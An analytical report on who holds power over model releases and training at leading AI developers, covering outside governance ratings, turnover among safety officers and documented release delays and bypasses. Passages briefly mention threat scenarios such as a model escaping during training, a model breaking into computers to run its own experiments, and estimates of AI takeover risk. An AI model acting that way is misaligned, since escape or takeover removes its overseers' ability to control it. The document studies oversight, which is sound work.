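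The strength of this case depends on what happens when one layer objects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the forum, the RSC and the AGI Safety Council would each miss a dangerous model one time in five, independently of the others. If any of them could block the release, the model would be released only when all three missed the danger, which would happen in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. Now suppose that only the forum can block it, and that when the forum misses the danger, a warning from the councils changes its mind half the time. At least one council would notice the danger in 96% of cases, so the model would be released in 0.2 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.5) = 10.4% of cases. That is about half the 20% failure rate of the forum alone, but 13 times the rate with three vetoes.

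Reviewers may also take less care when there are several of them, because each expects the others to catch mistakes. Managers at some banks seem to have policed themselves less after a chief risk officer arrived. If each body in the example misses the danger 40% of the time instead of 20%, the model gets through in 0.4 × (1 − 0.84 × 0.5) = 23.2% of cases. The company would then have been slightly safer with one careful forum and no councils.

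The less favourable reading is that responsibility is spread so widely that nobody has to answer for a decision. The RSC can say it only advised, the forum can point to the advice, and the governance function has no public identity. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 lawmakers accused the company of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. The published rules gave them no obvious way to tell which body had let the release go ahead.

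The written evidence better supports the less favourable reading. Google's published rules give only one body the right to approve releases, so the other layers can correct that body's mistakes only if it listens to them. The internal rules may well be clearer, since a company that launches so many products could hardly operate without knowing who signs off on what. If so, Google could publish the forum's membership and how it settles disagreements without revealing anything about its models.

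## The written powers compared across developers, with outside ratings

Among the three leading developers, Anthropic gives its safety officer the strongest individual rights, OpenAI discloses the most about who holds which powers, and Google discloses very little. In the table below, "no public answer" means that the published rules leave the question open.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
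|---|---|---|---|
| Release: who recommends? | No standing body, but staff comment on the Risk Report | SAG | RSC |
| Release: who decides? | Chief executive and RSO jointly | Chief executive or delegate | Launch Review forum |
| Release: who can block? | Either of them, and the board or the trust if marginal risk plays a major role | SSC | An unnamed "governance function", if the model has reached a critical level |
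| Release: who can reverse? | No public answer | Board | No public answer |
| Training: who recommends? | As for release | Training team, with a colleague's written dissent | RSC |
| Training: who decides? | As for release | Senior reviewers | No public answer |
| Training: who can block? | As for release | Any senior reviewer | No public answer |
| Training: who can reverse? | No public answer | No public answer | No public answer |
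| Rule changes: who proposes? | Chief executive and RSO | SAG | No public answer |
| Rule changes: who decides? | Board, after consulting the trust | Leadership | No public answer |
| Rule changes: who can block? | Board | No public answer | No public answer |
| Rule changes: who can reverse? | Board | Board, on a broad reading of its powers | No public answer |
| Who appoints the safety post? | No public answer | Leadership, for the SAG | No public answer |
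| Who can remove its holder? | No public answer | Leadership, by not renewing SAG members' terms | No public answer |

Google leaves ten of the 14 rows open, Anthropic four and OpenAI two. But some of OpenAI's entries are less solid than others, because the SSC's right to block a release does not appear in the Preparedness Framework and the vetoes over training come from initial guidelines.

Two of Anthropic's four gaps concern the RSO's own job. The RSO's right of joint approval is much weaker if the chief executive can replace the RSO, and the policy doesn't specify whether he can.

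None of the three explains who could overturn a decision to continue a training run. OpenAI's board can reverse leadership's decisions under the Preparedness Framework, but it is unclear whether this covers a run that the senior reviewers have approved.

### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

At Microsoft, designated senior executives have authority to manage risk, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI. They gave Microsoft the highest score of 12 developers for making clear who owns each risk, but found neither a dedicated risk officer nor a management-level risk committee. Microsoft does subject its framework to independent internal audit, which is unusual among AI developers.

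Meta's Chief AI Officer decides whether to release a model. Under Meta's April 2026 framework, research and product teams and other reviewers first assess the risk that remains after safeguards. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment, so the director probably can't release a model alone.

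It is less clear whether the director could stop a release that the Chief AI Officer wanted. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, who is also responsible for giving the director enough staff, money and computing power. Meta's board oversees regulatory compliance, but the framework gives it no stated power over deployment.

xAI names nobody. Its framework of August 2025, the version that the Index assessed, provides for owners of individual risks but doesn't specify who decides on deployment or who oversees that person. It also allows for the possibility that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark has revealed. An employee who thought a bad result should stop a launch couldn't tell from the framework whom to persuade.

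### The three lines model

Both sets of raters draw on the three lines model, a way of dividing responsibility for managing risk that many industries consider best practice. The first line is the people who take risks in their work, which at an AI developer means the teams that build and launch models, and their managers. The second line is the risk and compliance staff who set standards for the first line, monitor its work and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

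Suppose a team tests a model for help with cyberattacks but doesn't give it the tools a real attacker would have. The first line should fix the test. If it doesn't, the second line should notice and object to the launch. An auditor would later examine why the second line missed the problem, or why managers ignored its objection.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) proposes ways for AI companies to adopt the three lines of defense model. Schuett argues that it is often unclear who is responsible for managing AI risk, which could be the engineers, the legal department or the governance team, for example. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibility similarly to the model. Companies that sign it agree to assign responsibility for owning risks, for support and monitoring, and for assurance (to a head of internal audit, for example), and to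 have a board committee or another independent body oversee all three.

Anthropic's RSO approves releases, which is first-line work, and also oversees how the company carries out its policy, which is second-line work. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell which line the post was in. The distinction matters because an officer who has signed off on a launch can't independently challenge it afterwards.

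OpenAI's SAG is closer to a true second line, since it reviews other people's work and leaves the final decision to someone else. Meta has a director for risk who reports to the executive who approves the launch, so the second line answers to the first. Google's councils mostly advise, though some of their chairs also help run the business.

The third line, internal audit, is the weakest at almost every developer. Seven of the 12 developers in the SaferAI study, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for it. Microsoft scored highest, but got only 50% because it was unclear whether its auditors examine the AI risks themselves or only check that staff followed procedure. Anthropic's annual outside review, by design, checks only procedure. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

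Separating the lines has a drawback in AI development, because most of the people who understand a new model are the ones building it. An independent second line therefore needs its own testers.

### How the raters score governance

For the July 2026 edition of the Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3 on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains. It used public documents, news reports and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven independent experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew about, without fixed weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

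The Index's grade for Governance and Accountability is little help in judging who can stop a launch. Three of that domain's four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and whether it puts safety ahead of profit. The Index covers decision rights, advisers, audit and board oversight under Risk Governance, which is one of four indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain and gets no separate grade.

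SaferAI's study does score it separately. The researchers assessed 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, giving each from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The risk governance criteria fall into six groups:

- decision-making, including who owns each risk and how the company makes go/no-go decisions
- advice and challenge, including whether there is a risk officer or an advisory committee
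- internal and external audit
- oversight by the board or another body
- risk culture, including whether staff can speak up safely
- transparency about risks and about the governance structure itself

A developer that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 75%, compared with the median of 20%. Most of what the raters want is therefore already in at least one company's published rules.

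| Developer | SaferAI: risk governance | Index: Governance and Accountability | Index: Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | B- |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | C+ |
| Microsoft | 24% | Not rated | Not rated |
| xAI | 16% | F | D |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | C- | C |

SaferAI's figures here predate the July 2026 update of its ratings. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still had the commitment to pause, and Meta's previous framework.

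The two raters agree on the top two companies but not on Google, which ranks third in the Index and last in SaferAI's scores among the five companies both rated. This is probably mainly because SaferAI read only the frameworks, and Google's hardly describes its governance. The Index's reviewers could also consider Google's internal whistleblowing policy, which the company shared in the survey, and its record of dealing with dissent.

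### What the scores can and can't measure

SaferAI's overall score is a poor guide to how much power a risk officer has. In the mid-2025 scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, advice and challenge made up 20% of the governance score, and having an executive risk officer made up 17% of the advice and challenge portion. If the weights have stayed the same, Anthropic's 75% on this criterion contributes 0.20 × 0.17 × 75 ≈ 2.6 of its 49 points. Anthropic's RSO is the only safety officer at these companies with a published right of joint approval, but the points lost on this criterion if the post were abolished would barely change the company's score.

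The criteria also give more credit for having a body than for the power it holds. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee, the SAG, which the chief executive can ignore. It also scored 90% for board-level oversight, a score that doesn't depend on whether the SSC has its own analysts. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether commitments existed, not how good they were.

Both raters rely heavily on what companies disclose. In SaferAI's scores, this hurts vague documents more often than candid ones, because saying nothing earns 0%. When Google DeepMind replaced the names of three bodies with "appropriate governance function" in version 3.0 of its framework, SaferAI lowered the company's score for advice and challenge. The company's governance score fell from 16% in mid-2025 to 11% in the later study. xAI's fell from 23% to 16% after it changed several firm commitments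 into things it "may" do.

A company can still receive lower ratings on particular points because it disclosed more. SaferAI gave the SAG only 50% as a check on management, noting that OpenAI's leadership can decide without it. OpenAI might have scored higher if its framework had omitted that sentence. The Index recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the SAG, but that Google establish clear decision-making authority. Google's executives may well have the same power to overrule their councils, but the company hasn't published it, so reviewers have no clause to criticize.

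Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional commitment to pause raises the same problem. GovAI thought that being honest about constraints was, on balance, better than keeping commitments the company won't follow in practice. One of the Index's reviewers thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", and the Index advises Anthropic to reverse it. Both views could be right, because the new policy commits Anthropic to less and is probably a better forecast of what it will do. A single grade can't measure those two things separately. Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework.

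A company can also earn a better rating for its document than its conduct deserves. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a summary of test results), although it had committed to sharing such results. A company with strict internal reviews but a short public framework would look worse than it is. This may be true of Google, and neither rating could rule it out.

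Small differences in the scores mean very little. OpenAI's framework has not changed since April 2025, but SaferAI scored its risk governance at 38% in mid-2025, and the later study gives 35% in its results and 39% in its discussion. The Index lists OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another. The gap between Anthropic's 49% and Google's 11% is much too large for such inconsistencies to explain.

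The Index's evidence on decision rights also has gaps. Its entry on oversight at OpenAI relies on the Preparedness Framework and leaves out the SSC's power to halt a release, a serious omission in a comparison of who can stop what. The evidence also predates OpenAI's vetoes over training runs and Google DeepMind's change of leadership.

Neither rater is completely detached from the companies it rates. SaferAI gave its second-highest governance score, 38%, to G42, an Emirati technology company whose framework it had helped write, a role the study discloses. One of the Index's seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, whose staff helped write *Not For Private Gain*, which criticizes OpenAI. These connections are a reason to check the raters' reasoning. SaferAI makes this easy by publishing its explanation for every score.

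### Should the chief executive have the last word?

The companies have said little in public about their grades. Mistral, the French developer that came last in the Index, replied that the assessment doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its objection is fair for some indicators, since a developer can't monitor a model that runs on other people's computers. But the objection is weak on governance, because a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it and so has even more reason to make clear who approves the release.

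None of the developers seems to have answered the Index by arguing that final accountability should rest with the chief executive, but OpenAI's framework implies this by making leadership responsible for accepting the risks that remain. There is a serious case for that view. If one person makes the decision, everyone knows whom to blame, and the board can dismiss that person. A staff committee with the final say would have power without comparable responsibility. Its members might refuse too often, because they would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a useful product. A chief executive could also use the committee's approval to deflect blame.

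The argument works better for mistakes that a company can survive and learn from, because dismissing a chief executive after a catastrophe doesn't undo the harm. The argument also depends on the directors knowing enough about the decision to judge it.

Anthropic's chief executive is accountable for every release he approves, but he also needs the Responsible Scaling Officer's agreement. The South Korean company Naver goes further and gives the final decision on risk to its board or the board's risk management committee, according to Stelling and colleagues.

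The Index's advice to OpenAI would achieve less than it appears to if the company changed nothing else, because leadership could still replace the SAG's chair. To prevent that, OpenAI would also have to give someone else, such as the SSC, the power to appoint the chair.

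## Who held the posts: appointments, vacancies and reorganisations

OpenAI has had three heads of Preparedness since late 2023, and none of them kept the job for a full year. Anthropic has named two Responsible Scaling Officers over roughly the same period, and the second has probably served for more than two years. The difference in tenure is weak evidence that safety staff have more power at Anthropic, because people leave jobs for many reasons and an officer who approves everything may stay for years.

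### Three heads of Preparedness

Some of these dates are approximate, because OpenAI moved the first two heads without a public announcement.

| Period | Who held the post | Length | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| By December 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | About 7 months | Work on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| July 2024 to late March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | About 8 months | "Intern" on a healthcare team at OpenAI, then head of recruiting |
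| July to November 2024 | Lilian Weng, sharing oversight with Candela | About 4 months | Left, and later joined the start-up Thinking Machines Lab |
| Late March 2025 to February 2026 | No dedicated head | About 10 months | OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025 |
| February to about the end of July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | About 5 months | Work at OpenAI on the implications of self-improving AI |
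| Since about the end of July 2026 | No publicly named successor | About 4 months so far | |

In April 2025, an anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, that Mądry, an MIT professor, had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". If this one person's opinion was right, OpenAI removed most of its safety staff's power by moving him to another job. His new job still had some connection with safety, according to *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025).

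Candela then took over, while a more junior colleague, Tejal Patwardhan, managed the team day to day. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes both Candela and Weng as overseeing the work. Weng also headed safety systems, so Preparedness was only part of her job. In April 2025 Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern three weeks earlier and was building things again after 11 years without contributing any code. His account suggests he chose the move.

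OpenAI then went about ten months without a dedicated head of Preparedness. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work and that the company had consolidated all governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Sandhini Agarwal had by then chaired the group for two months. The spokesperson said she was in effect running all of the governance work, including judging which safeguards a model needed. During the vacancy, she probably had more influence over risk findings than a head of Preparedness would have.

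The December 2025 advertisement offered $550,000 a year plus equity, though Rogelberg gives the listed salary as $555,000. Altman warned that it would be "a stressful job". The new head would run tests, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release. But the written rules left those judgments to the SAG, so the SAG had the stronger claim to decide if it and the new head disagreed.

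The salary is hard to interpret because Ellul and Yerramilli, in their study of banks, took high pay relative to other executives as the sign of a strong risk officer, and outsiders can't make that comparison from a base salary. The post's position in the company is more informative. It was inside the Safety Systems organisation, so the holder worked below the head of safety systems and even further below the board.

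Altman announced in February 2026 that OpenAI had hired Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. His later brief is AI self-improvement, which The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes as narrower and probably harder. It is one of the three areas of severe risk in the Preparedness Framework, and he is no longer responsible for the other two.

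The OpenAI post has had a dedicated holder for about 20 of the 36 months since December 2023. All three heads left it for other jobs at the company.

### Did OpenAI disband the team?

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this and told journalists that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

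In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks, and nobody seems to dispute that Scandinaro was no longer head of Preparedness. The accounts differ about whether these leaders and their staff still form one team, and therefore about how much had changed.

News outlets handled the denial differently. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its first version and reported that Scandinaro's departure from the post was the only change to the team. The Next Web kept its original article but added a note at the top with OpenAI's denial, pointing out that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story and that OpenAI did not dispute the arrangement of separate leaders.

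Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as a team. In April 2025, more than a year before the *Financial Times* story, OpenAI had said that several teams shared the preparedness work. The company may have brought the work together under Scandinaro and then split it again, or the team may have been a loose group all along. If it was always a loose group, "disbanded" exaggerates what happened in July 2026, but saying that the team was not disbanded is also less reassuring than it sounds.

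Who now combines the separate findings matters more. A model that falls just short of the thresholds for both cybersecurity and self-improvement might be more dangerous than either result suggests, because a model that can break into computers could use them to run its own experiments. A head of Preparedness would have seen both results early and had time to consider them together. According to OpenAI, Jain is now the first manager above all the leaders, and also runs the rest of safety. The SAG should see the results too, but only after staff have written them up.

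There is a reasonable case for splitting the work. The Next Web notes that a central team can become a place where people file warnings that no one acts on, and that analysts who sit with the engineers may understand the models better. But people outside the company could hold a single named team responsible for a finding, and OpenAI has not named the leaders who replaced the team.

OpenAI slowed its next model over cybersecurity risks in early August, just after Scandinaro left the post. This suggests that the company did not need a head of Preparedness to reach a finding that would slow a model. But OpenAI has not said who made that decision, and the earlier work of Scandinaro's team may have contributed to it.

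Neither side appears to have published anything since August that settles the dispute.

### Safety moves under research

OpenAI had already changed the reporting line above the Preparedness post. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and head of alignment, and expanded her title to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 and taken over from Weng in 2024. His responsibilities included the preparedness tests. Jain replaced him on an interim basis and reports to Glaese, according to WIRED.

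Glaese in turn reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to the newsletter post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. A biological risk specialist who thinks a model is too dangerous therefore reports up through Jain, Glaese and Chen, two of whom must also deliver research.

Chen justified the change by saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes the alternative as a final checkpoint before launch. Chen has a point, because a reviewer who works alongside the researchers can change the training data or ask for a different test, while one who first sees the finished model can do little except object. Early involvement also helps with dangers that arise before launch, such as a model escaping during training.

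Critics answered that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Chen's arrangement is probably better for most safety problems, which researchers would be glad to fix if they knew about them. The critics are concerned with the few cases in which fixing the problem would mean missing a launch date, because a safety manager then has to oppose the people who decide on the manager's budget and promotion.

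Chen gave another reason in his memo to staff, which WIRED saw. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had fallen greatly. This could be an argument for starting safety work sooner, because the final review has become too short. It could also mean that safety staff must keep up with a schedule that researchers set. The reorganisation fits both readings, and telling them apart would take evidence about particular launches.

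The move also affects the veto over training runs that OpenAI gave its head of safety two months later. If Jain holds that veto, she would have to use it against a research programme that her own managers help to run. Her position was also temporary, at least in July, when OpenAI was looking for a permanent head. A temporary head who wants the permanent job has a reason to avoid a fight with the people who will fill it. In its August statement, however, OpenAI called her "our head of safety", without the word "interim".

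According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. The lack of independence that critics describe may therefore have existed for much of that period, before this change.

### Longer tenures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Sam McCandlish was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer for roughly the first year of its policy. Jared Kaplan succeeded him in October 2024, when version 2.0 of the policy came out. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a change since, so Kaplan probably still holds the post.

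McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer after the 2024 handover, which Anthropic announced publicly. He and Kaplan both had other senior jobs, so neither depended on the post for his rank. Anthropic was also hiring a head of responsible scaling at the time. That person might do much of the daily work, in which case Kaplan's long tenure is weak evidence about turnover among the staff who run the policy.

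Kaplan's tenure is also poor evidence of how he has used his authority. If he has been the officer throughout, he has seen the policy through seven revisions since version 2.0, according to Anthropic's changelog. One of them, which he would have proposed jointly with the chief executive, dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. He would have stayed in the post whether he judged that revision independently, agreed with the reasons for it and negotiated something in return, such as the new Risk Reports, or simply signed whatever the chief executive wanted.

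Google DeepMind has had the least turnover in these posts. Lila Ibrahim and Helen King have led the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Shane Legg the AGI Safety Council, since at least April 2025. But Google reorganised in 2026 and its framework no longer names the councils, so they could have lost influence even with the same chairs.

### Changes on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Five senior employees were also members, including Mądry, Weng and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Several members were therefore running the projects whose safety the committee was supposed to advise on.

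Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, thought the company had probably removed him to address concerns about conflicts of interest. OpenAI declined to explain his departure when Obsolete asked. His exit made the committee more independent, though he remained a director and could still speak on safety at full board meetings.

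By April 2025, the only employees from the original committee still in the same or similar roles were Pachocki and Matt Knight, the head of security. Mądry had moved to other work, Weng had left, and John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment, had gone to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines Lab.

The committee has been steadier since then. It still had four members in November 2025, when Kolter said that the restructuring agreements largely confirmed powers it already had, according to Fortune (2025). In the more than two years that Kolter has chaired it, OpenAI has changed its head of safety systems twice and moved two heads of Preparedness to other work. The committee's members may remember OpenAI's promises about earlier models better than the managers who brief them do.

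Paul Christiano joined the committee on September 9, 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and the company. The OpenAI Foundation says he is a director of only the nonprofit and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

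In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of losing control of AI very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but warned that these numbers expressed his beliefs only roughly. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He called his decision neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and urged people to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

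Joining the board does not seem to have silenced him. In November he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He also said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen and did not say where others at the company stood. His public call for his own company to stop part of its research shows that he isn't on the board just to reassure people, but OpenAI doesn't have to change anything in response to an interview.

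The committee's clearest power is over releases, which doesn't cover what Christiano asked for. A reader of the LessWrong version of his statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), quoted the passage of OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general that lets the committee halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. That is a strong right, because management cannot defend a launch simply by showing that it followed the framework. But a new training algorithm is not a release, so to stop work on one, Christiano would have to persuade management or rely on the committee's vaguer right to require measures that reduce risk.

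### Christiano's outside ties

Christiano still works for the US government, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations in this role. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports suspicions that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation, and gives several other examples from OpenAI and Anthropic.

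The recusal deals with the most obvious problem, that he might go easy on OpenAI's models or be hard on its competitors' while testing them for the government. It also means CAISI loses his help with the evaluations he knows best. It does less about the more general worry that officials who hope to join a board later will treat companies gently, though no rule for a single director could do much about that.

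Christiano also has ties to the rest of the industry. He once shared a house with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and he served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until 2024. METR, one of the four organisations now assessing OpenAI from the inside, grew out of the nonprofit he founded. He may therefore understand METR's findings better than the other directors do, but he may also find it harder to be sceptical of them. The field is so small that committee members with no such ties would probably be unable to follow the technical arguments.

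Some of the sharpest questions came from AI safety researchers. Under the LessWrong version of the statement, one critic argued that Christiano's association with OpenAI would commit him to not speaking frankly about AI companies. Others asked about the agreement he signed when he left OpenAI in 2021, which restricted criticism of the company. Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement and had never addressed it publicly. He also said he held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and holds none now. His silence about the agreement gives the critics some support, but his November interview counts against the prediction that he would not speak frankly.

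### What turnover can prove

OpenAI has been losing executives in many roles. The Next Web cites Business Insider's count of 12 departures between January and August 2026. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, had been in her job for only eight months when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told her that her time there was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. Candela was head of Preparedness for about as long. *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also left its top communications post empty for ten months, about as long as the gap between Candela and Scandinaro. The communications vacancy does not suggest that OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, was indifferent to its reputation. The post stayed empty partly because it was hard to fill. Hazelbaker,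 who later took the job, had turned it down in the spring.

These comparisons make short tenures weaker evidence of weak authority, but they are still evidence. If a senior post at a company like OpenAI normally loses its holder once every two occupied years, three departures in 20 occupied months would happen by chance about 5% of the time, assuming departures are independent. If the normal rate is once a year, the figure is about 23%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the normal rate, because the count of 12 departures doesn't include how many executives stayed. People also noticed the Preparedness post partly because it kept changing hands, so it isn't a randomly chosen example.

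The kind of departure matters more than the number. OpenAI's three heads of Preparedness all moved to other work inside the company. Managers can arrange such a move quickly and need not explain it to anyone outside. It can sideline someone, but it can also be what the person wanted, as Candela suggested in his own case. The moves show that the post gave its holders no visible protection, such as a fixed term or a requirement that the board approve their removal.

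Outsiders learn most from a resignation when the person explains it. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team that OpenAI dissolved in 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was well placed to judge, but he was also a party to a dispute over priorities. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April that year, estimated that by August only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence were still at OpenAI. He described the exits to Fortune (2024) as people "individually giving up". Heidecke's departure two years later is much harder to interpret. It followed a reorganisation that reduced his area's independence, which suggests a disagreement but doesn't establish one.

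Promotions are ambiguous too. Glaese gained responsibility for safety in July 2026, and King became a vice president at Google. Each company evidently trusted the person it promoted, but that could be because she gives good advice that executives follow or because she seldom causes trouble. Someone can also get a grander title while losing responsibilities. When OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team early in 2026, it moved the seven employees elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He left within months.

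A long vacancy is better evidence about a post than a departure, because it shows whether the company can manage with the post empty. OpenAI kept releasing models while it had no head of Preparedness. GPT-4.1, for example, came out about three weeks after Candela stepped down. This suggests that no release depended on the head's approval, which fits the written framework. The SAG had taken over the decisions, so releases may still have been checked.

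Long tenures also need careful interpretation. Kolter, Kaplan and Legg have each outlasted many colleagues, but only Kolter's committee has a public record of asking for delays. That record is much better evidence of authority than his two years as chair. To judge Kaplan's and Legg's authority, outsiders would need to know what they objected to and what happened next.

Turnover can also weaken a strong post, because an adviser's influence depends on knowledge and a new arrival knows less than most colleagues. Scandinaro had about five months to learn OpenAI's models, tests and internal politics before he moved on. In July 2026 OpenAI also lost Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal, who had chaired the SAG during the earlier vacancy, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* and Gizmodo. Their successors may have the same rights on paper but will need time to learn when to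 use them.

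## Release decisions: when a committee or officer delayed, approved or was bypassed

No public record shows a risk officer or safety committee permanently blocking a release that the chief executive wanted. There have been some delays, several alleged shortcuts and one cancelled model, and the US government once took two models off the market.

### Two delays, under oath

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), has given the best evidence so far of a safety committee slowing a release. He testified on May 12, 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of illegally abandoning its nonprofit purpose. Lopatto and Field (2026), reporting live from the court, quoted him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cites, the committee had asked many other times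 for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed models. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

He did not say which models were delayed, for how long or why, so the requests could have held back a flagship model for a month or a minor update for two days. It is also unclear how much force a "request" had. In November 2025 Fortune quoted Kolter describing the same power to request delays until certain safeguards were in place. He declined then to say whether the committee had ever used it, and the number of requests became public only because Musk sued.

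If either request came before the October 2025 restructuring agreements, OpenAI's management complied even though the committee's authority was based on a blog post, which would be a good sign.

One of the two delays may have been in July 2025, when Sam Altman postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, about a week before its planned launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that he wanted more time to test high-risk areas. Aidan Clark, a research leader, pointed out that OpenAI could not withdraw the model after release. The company released it in early August. Altman presented the delay as the team's own choice and didn't mention the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee demanded the delay or he wanted it anyway.

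Kolter's testimony is strong evidence that the delays happened, because he had direct knowledge, he was under oath, and OpenAI's records could have contradicted him. It is weaker evidence that the delays mattered. OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission, so Kolter, as a director of the nonprofit, had some reason to make its oversight sound active.

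The informal delays may be more informative than the two formal ones. A part-time director who asks for more data needs to claim only that nobody has yet shown the model to be safe, not that it is dangerous. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior has the same option. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, so the committee had plenty of people to ask for data.

### The safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

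Before the SSC existed, OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. People who were at OpenAI at the time have described three occasions in 2022 and 2023 when OpenAI or Microsoft bypassed this board or gave a false account of its decisions.

According to Keach Hagey's March 2025 article in the *Wall Street Journal*, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

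The second was a test in India. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that Microsoft had put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine there before the safety board had evaluated the model, according to the summary site NeuronFeed. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* adds that she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk. She objected because she wanted "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

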